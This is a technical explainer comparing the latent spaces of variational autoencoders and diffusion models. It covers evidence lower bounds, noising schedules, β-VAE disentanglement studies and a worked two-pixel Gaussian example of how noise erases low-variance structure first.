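# Why the intermediate latents of diffusion models are hard to interpret, compared with VAE latent spaces

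## What a VAE encodes and what a diffusion model encodes

A generative model learns from examples, such as a large collection of photographs, to produce new examples of the same kind. Many generative models use latent variables, which are quantities that do not appear in the data but that the model treats as giving rise to it. For photographs of faces, useful latent variables might be the pose of the head, the direction of the light and the age of the person. If a trained model represented such quantities in an interpretable form, people could see what it had learned about faces and control the picture by changing one quantity at a time.

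The variational autoencoder (VAE), which Diederik Kingma and Max Welling introduced in 2013, turns each image into a short list of numbers and rebuilds the image from that list. A diffusion model starts from pure noise and removes it in many small steps until an image remains. The intermediate images are formally latent variables too, although they look like a picture covered in static. Researchers commonly regard the VAE's list of numbers as interpretable and the diffusion model's noisy images as uninterpretable. How accurate this view is depends on what each model computes.

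### The variational autoencoder

A VAE has a prior p(z), a fixed distribution over latent codes z that is usually a standard Gaussian (every coordinate independent, with mean 0 and variance 1). Its decoder p(x|z) is a neural network that turns a code into an image x. Its encoder q(z|x) is a second network that takes an image and returns a distribution over the codes that could have produced it, usually a Gaussian with a separate mean and variance for each coordinate. To generate an image, one draws z from the prior and runs the decoder on it.

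Ideally, training would maximise log p(x), the log probability that the model assigns to real images. But p(x) is an integral over every possible code, and with a neural network as decoder nobody can compute it. Training therefore maximises a quantity that never exceeds log p(x), the evidence lower bound. Luo (2022), in *Understanding Diffusion Models*, a tutorial that derives both kinds of model from this bound, writes it for the VAE as

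log p(x) ≥ E_q(z|x)[ log p(x|z) ] − KL( q(z|x) ‖ p(z) )

The left-hand term of the bound is the reconstruction term. The encoder produces a code for x, the decoder turns the code back into an image, and the term is high when that image is close to the original. If the decoder is a Gaussian with fixed variance, the term is the negative squared error between the two images, times a scale factor. The other term is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another and is zero only when the two are identical. It penalises the encoder when its distribution over codes differs from the prior.

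For a Gaussian encoder, the penalty on one coordinate with mean μ and variance σ² is ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²). The penalty is zero when μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every image, in which case the coordinate carries no information about the image. Reducing σ to 0.1 raises the penalty to about 1.8 even when μ is 0, so it lowers the total loss only if reconstruction improves by more than that. Without the penalty, the model would be close to an ordinary autoencoder, and Lai, Song and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Principles of Diffusion Models* that random codes in an ordinary autoencoder usually decode to meaningless output. If the penalty were the only term in the loss, the encoder would return the prior for every image, and the code would carry no information about any of them.

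Training the encoder is important for interpretation because it determines what the code stores. The VAE samples its code as z = μ(x) + σ(x)·ε, where ε is standard Gaussian noise, so that reconstruction errors can propagate back through z and adjust the encoder. The code is usually much shorter than the image, so the encoder must also learn which information to keep. Neither term of the training loss measures pose or age, however, so the learned coordinates may not match anything a person would name.

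### From stacked codes to noisy images

A hierarchical VAE stacks several codes. One encoder maps x to z_1, another maps z_1 to z_2, and so on up to z_T; the decoders run the same chain downwards. In the Markovian version each level depends only on its neighbour, so the whole model factorises as

p(x, z_1, …, z_T) = p(z_T) · p(z_{T−1}|z_T) ⋯ p(z_1|z_2) · p(x|z_1)

Hierarchical VAEs are attractive because their upper levels can hold coarse structure while lower levels fill in detail. But they are awkward to train because, as Lai and colleagues explain, the lower levels and the decoder can often reconstruct the image by themselves, which leaves the upper levels with little to learn from.

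Luo obtains a diffusion model from this hierarchy by imposing three restrictions:

- Every latent has exactly the same dimension as the data.
- The encoder at each step is a linear Gaussian rule set in advance, which shrinks the previous state a little and adds Gaussian noise.
- The amounts of noise are such that the last state, x_T, has a standard Gaussian distribution.

Since the latents now have the shape of an image, one symbol serves for all of them: x_0 is the clean image and x_1 to x_T are its noisy states. A single step of this forward process is x_t = √α_t · x_{t−1} + √(1 − α_t) · ε, with α_t a number slightly below 1. Sums of independent Gaussians are again Gaussian, so any number of steps collapses into one:

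x_t = √ᾱ_t · x_0 + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε, where ᾱ_t = α_1 · α_2 ⋯ α_t

This noising formula describes everything the encoder of a diffusion model does. (Lai and colleagues use ᾱ for the square root of the ᾱ_t used here.) The signal-to-noise ratio, SNR = ᾱ_t / (1 − ᾱ_t), measures how much of the image is left. It is 99 when ᾱ_t is 0.99, 1 when ᾱ_t is 0.5, and about 0.01 when ᾱ_t is 0.01.

Chen (2025), in *A Frequentist Statistical Introduction to Variational Inference, Autoencoders, and Diffusion Models*, notes that practitioners normally set the noise schedule by hand but could learn it, and Luo shows how to do so with a network that outputs the SNR at each step. Learning the schedule changes only how fast noise is added. Each state is still a weighted sum of the image and random noise, with the same weights for every image and every pixel.

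All the remaining learning happens in the reverse process, which plays the part of the decoder. A neural network, the denoiser, takes x_t and the step number t and supplies the mean of a Gaussian distribution for the slightly cleaner state x_{t−1}. The correct distribution of x_{t−1} given x_t alone is out of reach, because it depends on the unknown distribution of all images. Given the clean image as well, it is an ordinary Gaussian whose mean is a weighted combination of x_t and x_0. During training the clean image is available, so it can serve as the target. Luo shows that the part of the bound belonging to step t then reduces to

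½ · ( SNR(t−1) − SNR(t) ) · ‖ x̂_0(x_t, t) − x_0 ‖²

averaged over the random noise, where x̂_0 is the denoiser's estimate of the clean image. Training a diffusion model amounts to showing a network noisy images and correcting its guesses about the clean ones.

The diffusion model's variational bound is derived in the same way as the VAE's and takes the same form when T = 1. It also keeps the KL term between the encoder's output and the prior, which here compares x_T with a standard Gaussian. In a VAE, this term competes with reconstruction to shape the code, but a diffusion model with a fixed schedule has no encoder network for the term to train. The term therefore has no trainable parameters, and its value is practically zero from the start.

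### Noise, clean image and score

Papers on diffusion describe the denoiser as predicting the noise, the clean image or the "score", and these can sound like three kinds of model. They are one. For noise and clean image the reason is plain from the noising formula, which rearranges to

x_0 = ( x_t − √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε ) / √ᾱ_t

The denoiser already has x_t as input, so an estimate of ε gives an estimate of x_0 by arithmetic, and the other way round.

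The score is the gradient of the log density of the noisy data, ∇ log p(x_t). It is an arrow, at each point in the space of noisy images, towards more probable noisy images. Its link to denoising is a result from statistics, Tweedie's formula, which for the noising rule above reads

√ᾱ_t · E[x_0 | x_t] = x_t + (1 − ᾱ_t) · ∇ log p(x_t)

Here E[x_0 | x_t] is the average of all clean images that could have led to x_t, each weighted by its probability given x_t. One step of the right length along the score therefore gives the average clean image, up to a scale factor. Combining the two formulas gives ∇ log p(x_t) = −E[ε | x_t] / √(1 − ᾱ_t), so the score is the average noise, negated and rescaled. Luo writes this identity with the actual noise ε in place of its average, but it holds only for the average, because x_t alone does not determine which noise was added.

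The best prediction for a network trained on squared error is the conditional average, so even a perfect denoiser outputs an average of the clean samples that could have produced x_t, weighted by their probability. Suppose the data consist of a single number, equally often −1 and +1. The best estimate of x_0 is then tanh( √ᾱ_t · x_t / (1 − ᾱ_t) ). At ᾱ_t = 0.5 and x_t = 0, the estimate is 0, a value that never occurs in the data. When x_t = 1, the estimate is only about 0.1 at ᾱ_t = 0.01, but almost exactly 1 at ᾱ_t = 0.99. Lai and colleagues give this averaging as the reason predicted clean images look blurry at high noise levels. They also attribute the blur of VAE outputs to averaging, because where the codes of different images overlap, the best decoder averages those images.

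### Stochastic and deterministic sampling

Generation begins with a draw of x_T from a standard Gaussian. In stochastic sampling, the method of the original denoising diffusion probabilistic models (DDPM), the denoiser estimates the noise ε̂ in the current state. The sampler removes part of it and then adds a small dose of fresh noise ε′:

x_{t−1} = (1/√α_t) · ( x_t − (1 − α_t)/√(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε̂ ) + σ_t · ε′

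Lai and colleagues describe the same update as estimating the clean image, moving to a point between the current state and that estimate, and adding noise. A run typically takes about 1,000 steps. The early steps set the global layout, and the late ones set the fine detail. Because the sampler adds fresh noise at nearly every step, two runs from the same x_T can produce different images.

Deterministic sampling leaves the fresh noise out. In continuous time, the forward process has a drift f, which shrinks the state, and a noise strength g. The probability-flow ODE (ordinary differential equation) replaces the random process with a smooth motion:

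dx/dt = f(x, t) − ½ · g(t)² · ∇ log p_t(x)

Individual states follow quite different paths under this equation and under random noising, but the distribution over all states at each time t is the same. Lai and colleagues derive this from the Fokker–Planck equation, which governs how probability densities evolve. Matching the distributions requires the factor ½; removing only the noise from the stochastic sampler would give the wrong distribution. Solving the equation from noise to data generates an image, and solving it from data to noise assigns each image a single noise code x_T. Under mild smoothness conditions, the map between images and noise codes is one-to-one.

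The most widely used deterministic sampler is DDIM (denoising diffusion implicit models), which Jiaming Song, Chenlin Meng and Stefano Ermon published in 2020. Its update puts the denoiser's two estimates back into the noising formula at the next lower noise level:

x_{t−1} = √ᾱ_{t−1} · x̂_0 + √(1 − ᾱ_{t−1}) · ε̂

With small steps, it approximates the probability-flow ODE. Running it backwards to find the noise code of a given image is called inversion.

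A photograph can be mapped to x_T by random noising or by inversion. Random noising leaves practically no trace of the photograph in x_T. Inversion calls the trained denoiser at every step and produces an x_T from which the sampler can rebuild the photograph, apart from numerical error. Across many photographs, both methods give the same Gaussian distribution, so they can't be distinguished by its statistics. The "fixed encoder" of a diffusion model is the random noising rule, whereas a noise code from inversion depends on what the denoiser has learned.

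### Luo's complaint

Luo ends the tutorial with a list of drawbacks, including that a diffusion model "does not produce interpretable latents." One reason is that a diffusion model's encoder is a given linear Gaussian rule that training cannot flexibly optimise, so the intermediate latents can only be noisy versions of the input. A VAE, by contrast, would "hopefully" arrive at a structured latent space by optimising its encoder. The other reason is that the latents have as many dimensions as the data, so they cannot be a compressed summary of it. Earlier in the tutorial, Luo names compression as a possible route to semantically meaningful structure.

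These two reasons are independent. A fixed rule can compress, as when software shrinks a photograph to a thumbnail, and a trained encoder can output as many numbers as it takes in. Diffusion models combine a fixed rule with full-size latents, which makes the complaint stronger than either reason alone would.

This argument is based on how the models are built. It is only a few sentences long, includes no experiment, and relies heavily on the word "hopefully". Chen is less optimistic about both kinds of model. In classical factor analysis, a statistical method for explaining many measurements by a few hidden causes, a latent variable stands for a construct that the researcher can defend on scientific grounds. Chen writes that latent variables in VAEs and diffusion models serve mainly to make the model flexible, and that the meaning of individual dimensions is often secondary. On that view,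 a VAE could learn a meaningful code, which the noising rule cannot, but it isn't required to.

The complaint that diffusion latents are hard to interpret concerns only the states x_1 to x_T, not the denoiser, where nearly all of the learning takes place.

### Five things called "latent"

Much confusion about diffusion models arises because researchers use the word "latent" for at least five objects. Different processes produce these objects, and a finding about one does not carry over to another.

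| Object | What it is | What produces it | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy state, x_t | The partly noised data at step t | The noising rule, or the sampler during generation | Same as the data |
| Noise code, x_T | The fully noised end state | A random draw, random noising, or inversion | Same as the data |
| Denoiser activations | The internal values of the network while it processes x_t | The trained denoiser, anew at every step | Set by the network's design |
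| Semantic code | A compact vector that a diffusion decoder receives as extra input | An added, trained encoder | Chosen by the designer, usually small |
| Autoencoder code | A compressed image on which the diffusion runs | A separately trained autoencoder | Smaller than the image |

Many denoisers are U-Nets, networks that shrink the image through successive layers and then enlarge it again. The activations at the narrowest layer are called h-space.

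Latent diffusion, the design behind Stable Diffusion and many other image generators, runs diffusion on an autoencoder's compressed code. The first versions of Stable Diffusion compress an image of 512 × 512 pixels with three colour values each into a grid of 64 × 64 positions with four values each, which is 48 times fewer numbers. The diffusion process then adds noise to that grid and removes it. Such a system contains both a trained code of the VAE type and noisy states of the same size, so a claim about whether "the latents of Stable Diffusion" are interpretable could refer to either. The code's properties come from the autoencoder, which does no diffusion.

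### Four tests of "interpretable"

The word "interpretable" is as loose as "latent". At least four properties go under it, and each allows a different test.

A representation is readable if a person can see what information it contains or a probe can extract that information. A linear probe is a classifier or regressor that researchers train to predict a property, such as whether a person in an image wears glasses, from a weighted sum of the representation's numbers. If the probe predicts the property accurately, the representation contains that information in an accessible form, though the model may not use it.

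A space is suitable for editing if moving along some direction in it has one predictable effect, such as adding a smile to any face without changing the hair or background. Pixel space doesn't meet this test, even though an ordinary photograph is easy to read, because no single direction added to every portrait makes each person smile.

A representation is compact if it is much smaller than the data. A diffusion model's noisy states are not compact, because they have the same dimension as whatever the diffusion runs on. However, a compact representation is not necessarily interpretable. A ZIP file is compact, but nobody can read its contents from the raw bytes or edit them by changing a single byte.

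The strictest test is disentanglement, where each coordinate tracks one factor of variation in the data, such as pose or lighting. Rotating the axes of a perfectly disentangled code can make each coordinate mix several factors, even though the code stays the same length and a linear probe can still find every useful direction. A VAE's standard Gaussian prior does not change under rotation, so the prior alone gives no basis for choosing the disentangled axes over the mixed ones.

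## How structured VAE latent spaces are

Luo hoped that a VAE would learn a structured latent space. Researchers have tested how often this happens, mostly on small, simple images whose factors of variation they know exactly. A common test set is dSprites, in which a white shape on a black background varies in horizontal position, vertical position, size, rotation and outline. A program draws every image from these five values, so researchers can check whether the coordinates of a learned code match them.

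### Why similar images get similar codes

A VAE samples its codes, so the decoder receives each one with some noise. Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*, treat each coordinate as a noisy communication channel and the KL penalty as a limit on the information that passes through it. To reduce the penalty, the encoder has to widen its distributions or move their centres closer together, and both changes make the distributions of different images overlap. A code drawn for image A may then be more typical of image B, and the decoder will output something like B. That error is small if A and B look alike, so the arrangement with the lowest loss puts similar images next to each other.

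"Similar" here means similar in pixel values, since the reconstruction term compares only those. Two photographs of the same person in different light may count as less similar than photographs of two different people in the same light.

Burgess and colleagues illustrated the effect with images of a blurry dot that varied only in horizontal and vertical position. An ordinary VAE spread these two factors over four coordinates. Changing one coordinate usually moved the dot smoothly, but in places a small change made the dot jump or produced two dots. When the researchers multiplied the KL penalty by 150, the model used only two coordinates, and a small change to either moved the dot only slightly.

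### Why some coordinates go unused

The same KL penalty removes information from coordinates that do not help reconstruction enough. Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, call a coordinate passive if the encoder returns roughly the prior for every image and the coordinate has no effect on the decoder's output. Active coordinates have a small σ and carry information. This split appeared early in training. They compared the full KL penalty with a simplified version that assumes the split. On all five of their data sets, the simplified penalty was within 3% of the full one for more than 90% of the training time. More recently, *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation* (2026) classified a coordinate as informative if its average KL divergence from the prior exceeded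 a chosen threshold.

In a linear VAE, we can calculate exactly which latent coordinates the decoder uses. The decoder multiplies the code by a matrix W and adds Gaussian noise of variance σ² to every pixel. Lucas, Tucker and colleagues (2019) showed in *Don't Blame the ELBO!* that the best such model matches principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which the data vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variance, and so on. If the data's variance λ along a component exceeds σ², the matching column of W has length √(λ − σ²). Otherwise the column is zero, because the model accounts for such small variation as noise.

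For example, suppose three components have variances λ of 4, 1 and 0.25, and σ² = 0.5. The columns then have lengths of about 1.87, 0.71 and 0, so the model doesn't use the third coordinate. The average KL divergence for each of the other two is ½ ln(λ/σ²), which gives about 1.04 and 0.35 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits).

Lucas and colleagues proved that the evidence lower bound of a linear VAE has no local maxima beyond those of log p(x). Training on the exact likelihood could therefore get stuck with unused coordinates too, although researchers usually attribute them to the KL term. Lucas and colleagues recommend learning σ² together with the other parameters, because too large a value hides real structure.

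### How the encoder selects axes

The surviving coordinates could still be mixtures of several factors. Rotating the code and adjusting W to match does not change the linear model's likelihood, so maximising the likelihood finds the space that the principal components span but not the individual components. Lucas and colleagues proved that the linear VAE does find the individual components if their variances differ.

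This is because the encoder's Gaussian has a diagonal covariance, so it adds independent noise to each coordinate. In the linear model, the true distribution of codes for a given image has covariance σ²(WᵀW + σ²I)⁻¹, which is diagonal only if the columns of W are at right angles to one another. For any other rotation, the encoder cannot match the true distribution, and the bound falls below log p(x).

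In a small example from Rolínek and colleagues, a decoder turns two coordinates x and y into the three values 4x + y, −3x + y and 5x − y. If the encoder adds noise with variances σ_x² and σ_y², the expected squared error from that noise is 50σ_x² + 3σ_y². The KL penalty limits how small the noise can be overall, which in this example fixes the product P = σ_x·σ_y. The encoder then minimizes the error, at about 24.5P, by giving x much less noise than y. After a 45-degree rotation of the code, the error becomes 30.5σ_x² + 22.5σ_y², and its minimum rises to about 52.4P. The error is now similarly sensitive to noise in both coordinates, so the encoder gains little by giving one less noise than the other.

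For deep, non-linear VAEs, Rolínek and colleagues proved a local version of this result, assuming that coordinates split into active and passive ones. Around each image, the loss favours a decoder in which small changes to different coordinates alter the output in perpendicular directions. To test the explanation, they replaced the encoder's diagonal covariance with an unrestricted one, which removes the preference for any rotation. They measured disentanglement on dSprites with a score from 0 to 1 that is high when one coordinate carries much more information about a factor than any other coordinate does. The average fell from 0.33 to 0.12, close to the 0.09 of an ordinary autoencoder. Runs varied widely (the 0.33 has a standard deviation of 0.15), but the diagonal covariance also scored higher than the unrestricted one on the synthetic data sets.

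This benefit was probably an accident, as the paper's title suggests. Rolínek and colleagues assume that designers chose the diagonal covariance because it is easy to compute. The diagonal covariance also separates directions by how much they change the picture, not by meaning. If two factors contribute equal variance, a linear model can encode mixtures of them just as well as the factors themselves.

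### β-VAE and its trade-off

In 2017, Irina Higgins and colleagues introduced the β-VAE, which multiplies the KL penalty by a number β, usually larger than 1:

E_q(z|x)[ log p(x|z) ] − β · KL( q(z|x) ‖ p(z) )

A larger β tends to separate factors better but makes reconstructions worse. *Disentangling Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders* (2018) relates β to how much the encodings of different images overlap. In a VAE with Gaussian decoder noise of fixed variance σ², multiplying the KL term by β gives the same optimum as replacing σ² with βσ². In the three-component example above, β = 3 raises the effective noise variance from 0.5 to 1.5. The component with variance 1 then drops out, and the code keeps only the largest component.

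Burgess and colleagues measured the order in which a model encodes factors as the limit on information rises. They gave a model the true dSprites factors, let it learn how much noise to add to each, and raised the limit from 0.5 to 25 nats during training. Below 5 nats, the model transmitted only the shape's position, since an error of a few pixels in position ruins the reconstruction. Size followed at about 6 nats. Reconstructions showed the correct outline by 15.4 nats and the correct rotation by 23.8. Because the model received the true factors as input, the experiment shows which factors are worth encoding first, but not that a VAE would discover them.

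Raising β also removes information about the image from the code. Averaged over the data, the KL term equals the mutual information between image and code (how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other) plus the divergence of the overall distribution of codes from the prior. A larger β penalizes both. In *Disentangling by Factorising* (2018), Kim and Mnih proposed FactorVAE, which keeps the ordinary VAE loss and adds a penalty on total correlation, a measure of how far the coordinates are from being independent. They caution that low total correlation is necessary for disentanglement but not sufficient. For example, a code that ignores the image altogether has a total correlation of zero.

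### The FactorVAE score and DCI

Two measures of disentanglement are useful for comparing VAEs with diffusion models, because researchers also apply them to encoders attached to diffusion decoders. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations and their Evaluation* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) describes both in detail.

The FactorVAE score, which comes from Kim and Mnih, tests whether holding one factor still also holds one coordinate still:

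1. Choose a factor, such as size, and give it one random value.
2. Draw 64 images that share this value and differ randomly in everything else.
3. Encode them and find the coordinate that varies least, relative to its usual variance across the data.
4. Repeat this many times and record which coordinate goes with which factor.

A majority-vote classifier then predicts the factor from the coordinate, and the score is its accuracy on new batches. A factor spread over two coordinates need not lower the score, as long as the classifier assigns neither coordinate to a different factor.

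In 2018, Cian Eastwood and Christopher Williams proposed disentanglement, completeness and informativeness (DCI) as separate properties. To measure disentanglement, one trains a predictor for each factor and records how much it relies on each coordinate. The reliance on each coordinate is then divided into shares, one per factor. The coordinate's score is 1 minus the entropy of these shares, scaled so that the score is 0 when the shares are even and 1 when only one factor's predictor relies on the coordinate. With two factors and shares of 0.9 and 0.1, the score is about 0.53. The final disentanglement score is the average over coordinates, weighted by their importance. Completeness is calculated the other way round, from each factor's shares over the coordinates, and is highest when each factor depends on a single coordinate. Informativeness is the accuracy of the predictions.

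Measures of disentanglement can contradict one another. Locatello and colleagues show two models of Shapes3D, a set of rendered scenes with a coloured object in a room, that look about equally disentangled when one varies their coordinates. One model scored higher on the mutual information gap (MIG), which compares the best and second-best coordinate for each factor (0.66 against 0.33), but lower on DCI disentanglement (0.77 against 0.94). A small difference between two models on one measure is therefore weak evidence about which code is better.

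### The impossibility theorem

All these measures require the true factors. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) proved that no method can guarantee disentanglement on arbitrary data without those factors. They showed that for any prior over z with two or more coordinates, all independent, there are infinitely many invertible functions f for which f(z) has the same distribution as z, although every coordinate of f(z) depends on every coordinate of z.

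For a Gaussian prior, a rotation is enough. Suppose that z₁ sets the pose of a head and z₂ the lighting, and define

u = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and v = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

Then u and v are also independent standard Gaussians. A decoder that recovers z₁ and z₂ from u and v before drawing the picture will produce the same images with the same probabilities, but changing u will alter both pose and lighting.

For other priors, the proof first makes each coordinate uniform by applying its cumulative distribution function, then converts the uniform values to Gaussian ones. It rotates the result with a matrix that has no zero entries and reverses the two conversions. The new coordinates have the same distribution as the original ones, but each depends on all of the original coordinates.

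The distribution of images is the same whether the factors are z₁ and z₂ or u and v, so a learning algorithm trained only on images cannot determine which pair generated them, however many images it has. The code it learns must be entangled with respect to at least one pair.

This is compatible with the linear VAE's ability to find individual principal components, because the theorem allows for inductive biases (preferences built into a method), and the diagonal covariance is one. Success depends on whether the bias suits the data. A VAE biased toward directions of unequal variance will recover pose and lighting if these happen to be such directions.

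### The study of 12,000 models

Locatello and colleagues then tested how well existing preferences suit the usual benchmarks. They compared six methods: β-VAE, a variant that relaxes the information limit during training (AnnealedVAE), FactorVAE, a related method that also penalises total correlation (β-TCVAE), and two methods that push the coordinates towards being uncorrelated (DIP-VAE-I and DIP-VAE-II). They ran each method at six penalty strengths, with 50 random seeds, on seven data sets, for a total of 12,600 combinations. Every run used the same network design, with a code of ten numbers. Four of the data sets were dSprites and variants of it with random colours, noisy backgrounds or patches of Edvard Munch's painting *The Scream*. The other three showed cars, small toys and the Shapes3D scenes.

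No method was consistently best, and the choice of method explained on average only 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%. The remaining 41% came from the random seed, which determines chance details of training such as the starting weights. A run with poor settings and a lucky seed often scored higher than one with good settings and an unlucky seed.

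Users could not reliably identify the good runs from reconstruction error, the KL term, the lower bound or total correlation, because none of these had a consistent relation to the disentanglement scores. Locatello and colleagues also tested whether settings chosen on a labelled data set could be reused. With a new seed but the same data set and measure, the chosen settings did at least as well as a random model in 80.7% of trials. This fell to 59.3% on a different data set and to 54.9% when the measure also changed, only slightly above the 50% expected by chance.

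Stronger penalties made the coordinates of random draws from the encoder less correlated, which was their immediate statistical aim. However, users normally take the encoder's mean as the code, and for most methods the coordinates of the mean became more correlated as the penalty grew. A higher disentanglement score also did not reliably mean that a classifier needed fewer labelled examples to learn the factors.

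The study used one network design and a fixed range of settings, so particular methods might do better with more tuning. The 2020 extension raised the count to over 14,000 models and added MPI3D, which contains real images of a robotic arm. The results were much the same. In a shorter paper, *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) mention a later heuristic for selecting models by their stability, and suggest using a small number of labels where available.

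### Information collapse at high β

Disentanglement scores typically peak at an intermediate β and then fall as β increases further. *Mutual Information Collapse Explains Disentanglement Failure in β-VAEs* (Vu, Wan and Wei, 2026) attributes the fall to codes losing their information about the factors. MIG measures the gap between two amounts of information, so it goes to zero when both amounts do. A low score at high β may therefore reflect lost information rather than entanglement.

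They proved that, in a linear model with Gaussian data, any β above 1 makes the code lose all information about the data. Each update of the model's parameters shrinks the encoder's matrix by a factor of about β. This result depends on a decoder that can learn any noise covariance. Such a decoder can reproduce the whole data distribution as noise without the code, so using the code doesn't increase the likelihood, and any extra KL penalty makes using it worse than ignoring it.

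Deep VAEs usually have less flexible decoders, and their decline is gradual. Vu and colleagues trained them on dSprites, Shapes3D and MPI3D with β from 1 to 256 and ten seeds per setting. Scores peaked at intermediate β and fell at high β, most clearly on MPI3D. When they continued training with an added penalty on squared reconstruction error, the models kept more information and scored better at high β. They acknowledge that the impossibility theorem still applies, because an informative code can have the wrong axes.

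### The autoencoders in latent diffusion

People often call the autoencoder in latent diffusion a VAE, but its latent code differs greatly from those in the benchmarks. Sander Dieleman explains in the 2025 essay *Generative modelling in latent space* that developers almost always scale the KL term down by several orders of magnitude, so β is far below 1. A full-strength penalty would limit the code so severely that reconstructions would suffer. As normally used, the term mainly suppresses extreme values and keeps the code within a reasonable range. Dieleman considers the "V" in "VAE" basically meaningless here and prefers the name "KL-regularised autoencoder".

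The rest of the training is also designed for reconstruction. One loss compares pixels, another compares features that a separate pretrained network extracts, and a third penalizes output that another network can tell apart from real images. These losses help the decoder produce convincing texture, such as grass, without the latent having to store every blade.

The shape of the code also matters. A traditional VAE compresses a whole image into one vector, whereas these autoencoders keep a grid in which each position mostly describes its own patch of the image. Stable Diffusion's grid still holds 16,384 numbers. Displayed as colours, its codes look like noisy, low-resolution versions of the pictures, in which animals are still recognisable. Dieleman calls them "advanced pixels" and says that they do not capture the meaning of the image.

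Some newer autoencoders add training objectives that organise the latent code further. One objective trains the code to predict the features of a pretrained vision network, and another trains it to rotate or rescale along with the image. These objectives are meant to make the code easier for a diffusion model to learn, which may or may not make it easier for a person to understand.

### Which of the four tests VAEs pass

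VAEs meet the compactness criterion most clearly. The benchmark models encode an image as just 10 or 15 numbers. The autoencoders used in latent diffusion also compress images, but much less.

How easily a factor can be read from a VAE's code depends on how strongly it affects the pixels. In the 2020 extension of the large study, reconstructions on most data sets were blurry but showed distinguishable objects, so the codes must have contained the information needed to tell the objects apart. On the dSprites images with *Scream* backgrounds, the reconstructions lost the shape entirely. The encoder had discarded the shape, so no probe could recover it from the code.

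The best evidence that VAE latents are useful for editing comes from models in which changing one coordinate has one visible effect, as with the dot images and Shapes3D. For photographs, Rolínek and colleagues reproduce an example from the β-VAE's developers in which one coordinate turns a celebrity's face from side to side. This single example gives little evidence of how many coordinates of a face model behave this well. A weakly penalised grid code is less useful for editing, because changing a value at one position mainly alters one patch of the picture.

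Some VAEs disentangle the factors of variation well on simple data sets, but the result depends heavily on the random seed, and a user needs labels to find out which runs succeeded.

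## What the mathematics says about the noisy states

A VAE's encoder learns which information about a picture to keep. A diffusion model's noising rule is not learned, but it also removes information in a definite order. A two-pixel picture is enough to show that order and where the remaining information ends up. Suppose the two pixels are jointly Gaussian across the data, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and that their covariance is 0.8 because neighbouring pixels tend to be alike.

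The covariance matrix Σ of these pictures has two principal directions. Along the shared direction, both pixels brighten or darken together, and the variance is 1.8. Along the difference direction, one pixel brightens as the other darkens, and the variance is 0.2.

### Noise erases weak variation first

Along a direction with variance λ, the noisy state x_t contains a signal of variance ᾱ_t·λ and noise of variance 1 − ᾱ_t. For Gaussian data, the information about x_0 that remains in x_t along that direction is

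½ ln(1 + SNR·λ)

measured in nats. For the two pixels, this gives:

| SNR | Shared direction (λ = 1.8) | Difference direction (λ = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.60 | 1.52 |
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.09 |
| 0.1 | 0.083 | 0.010 |
| 0.0001 | 0.00009 | 0.00001 |

At an SNR of 0.1, x_t retains about eight times as much information about the shared direction as about the difference. As the noise increases further, this ratio approaches 9, the ratio of the two variances.

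Diffusion adds the same amount of noise in every direction, so it hides the directions with the least variance first, whatever they represent. In a portrait, whether the eyes are open may affect a few dozen pixels, while the brightness of the background affects thousands. Noise hides whether the eyes are open long before it hides the background's brightness, although a viewer would probably care more about the eyes.

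The denoiser's output follows the same order. *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models* (Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan, 2026) analyses the best linear denoiser, which no other denoiser can beat when the data are Gaussian. Once we divide x_t by √ᾱ_t to undo the shrinking, this denoiser multiplies each component by λ/(λ + 1/SNR). At an SNR of 0.1, it keeps 15% of the shared component and 2% of the difference, so the two pixels of the predicted clean picture are almost equal. At an SNR of 10, it keeps 95% of the shared component and 67% of the difference.

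Training on a limited number of pictures makes this worse. Wang and colleagues show that a linear denoiser trained on a finite sample behaves, on average, as if the noise were stronger than it is, and that the error is largest for low-variance directions at low noise. They also show mathematically that two denoisers trained on separate samples disagree most along directions whose variance is close to this effective noise level. For photographs of faces, the denoisers disagree about the broad shape of the face at high noise and about fine patterns at low noise.

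For a given variance, a Gaussian signal retains the most information when Gaussian noise is added. Real images are not Gaussian, so the formula gives an upper limit on the information x_t can retain along any one direction. It does not show when a sampler settles the class or layout of a picture, which researchers have measured directly.

### The noise code of two pixels

The formula applies to random noising. Inversion, which runs deterministic sampling backwards, also ends in a state that looks like pure noise, but this noise code determines the picture. For Gaussian data, Khrulkov, Ryzhakov and colleagues (2022) found the exact code in *Understanding DDPM Latent Codes Through Optimal Transport*:

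x_T = Σ^(−1/2) · (x_0 − mean)

Their proof follows the probability-flow ODE along one principal direction at a time. If the clean data are Gaussian, so are the noisy data at every step, with variance ᾱ_t·λ + 1 − ᾱ_t along a direction that started with variance λ. The ODE is linear in this case, and its solution stretches or shrinks each direction by exactly the amount needed to match that variance. By step t, it has multiplied a point's component along the direction by

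√( (ᾱ_t·λ + 1 − ᾱ_t) / λ )

As ᾱ_t approaches 0, this factor approaches 1/√λ, and applying it to all directions together is the same as multiplying by Σ^(−1/2).

For the two pixels, the ODE shrinks the shared component to 0.75 of its size and enlarges the difference 2.24 times. In terms of the original pixels x₁ and x₂, the code is

(1.49x₁ − 0.75x₂, −0.75x₁ + 1.49x₂)

Each coordinate of the code still mostly describes one pixel. The first coordinate has a correlation of 0.89 with x₁ and 0.45 with x₂, and these values are swapped for the second.

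By contrast, a linear VAE with a single latent finds the leading principal component, for the reasons given in the previous section. Its encoder's mean is about 0.50(x₁ + x₂). The VAE loses the difference between the pixels, but its latent measures the picture's overall brightness, which a person could easily name.

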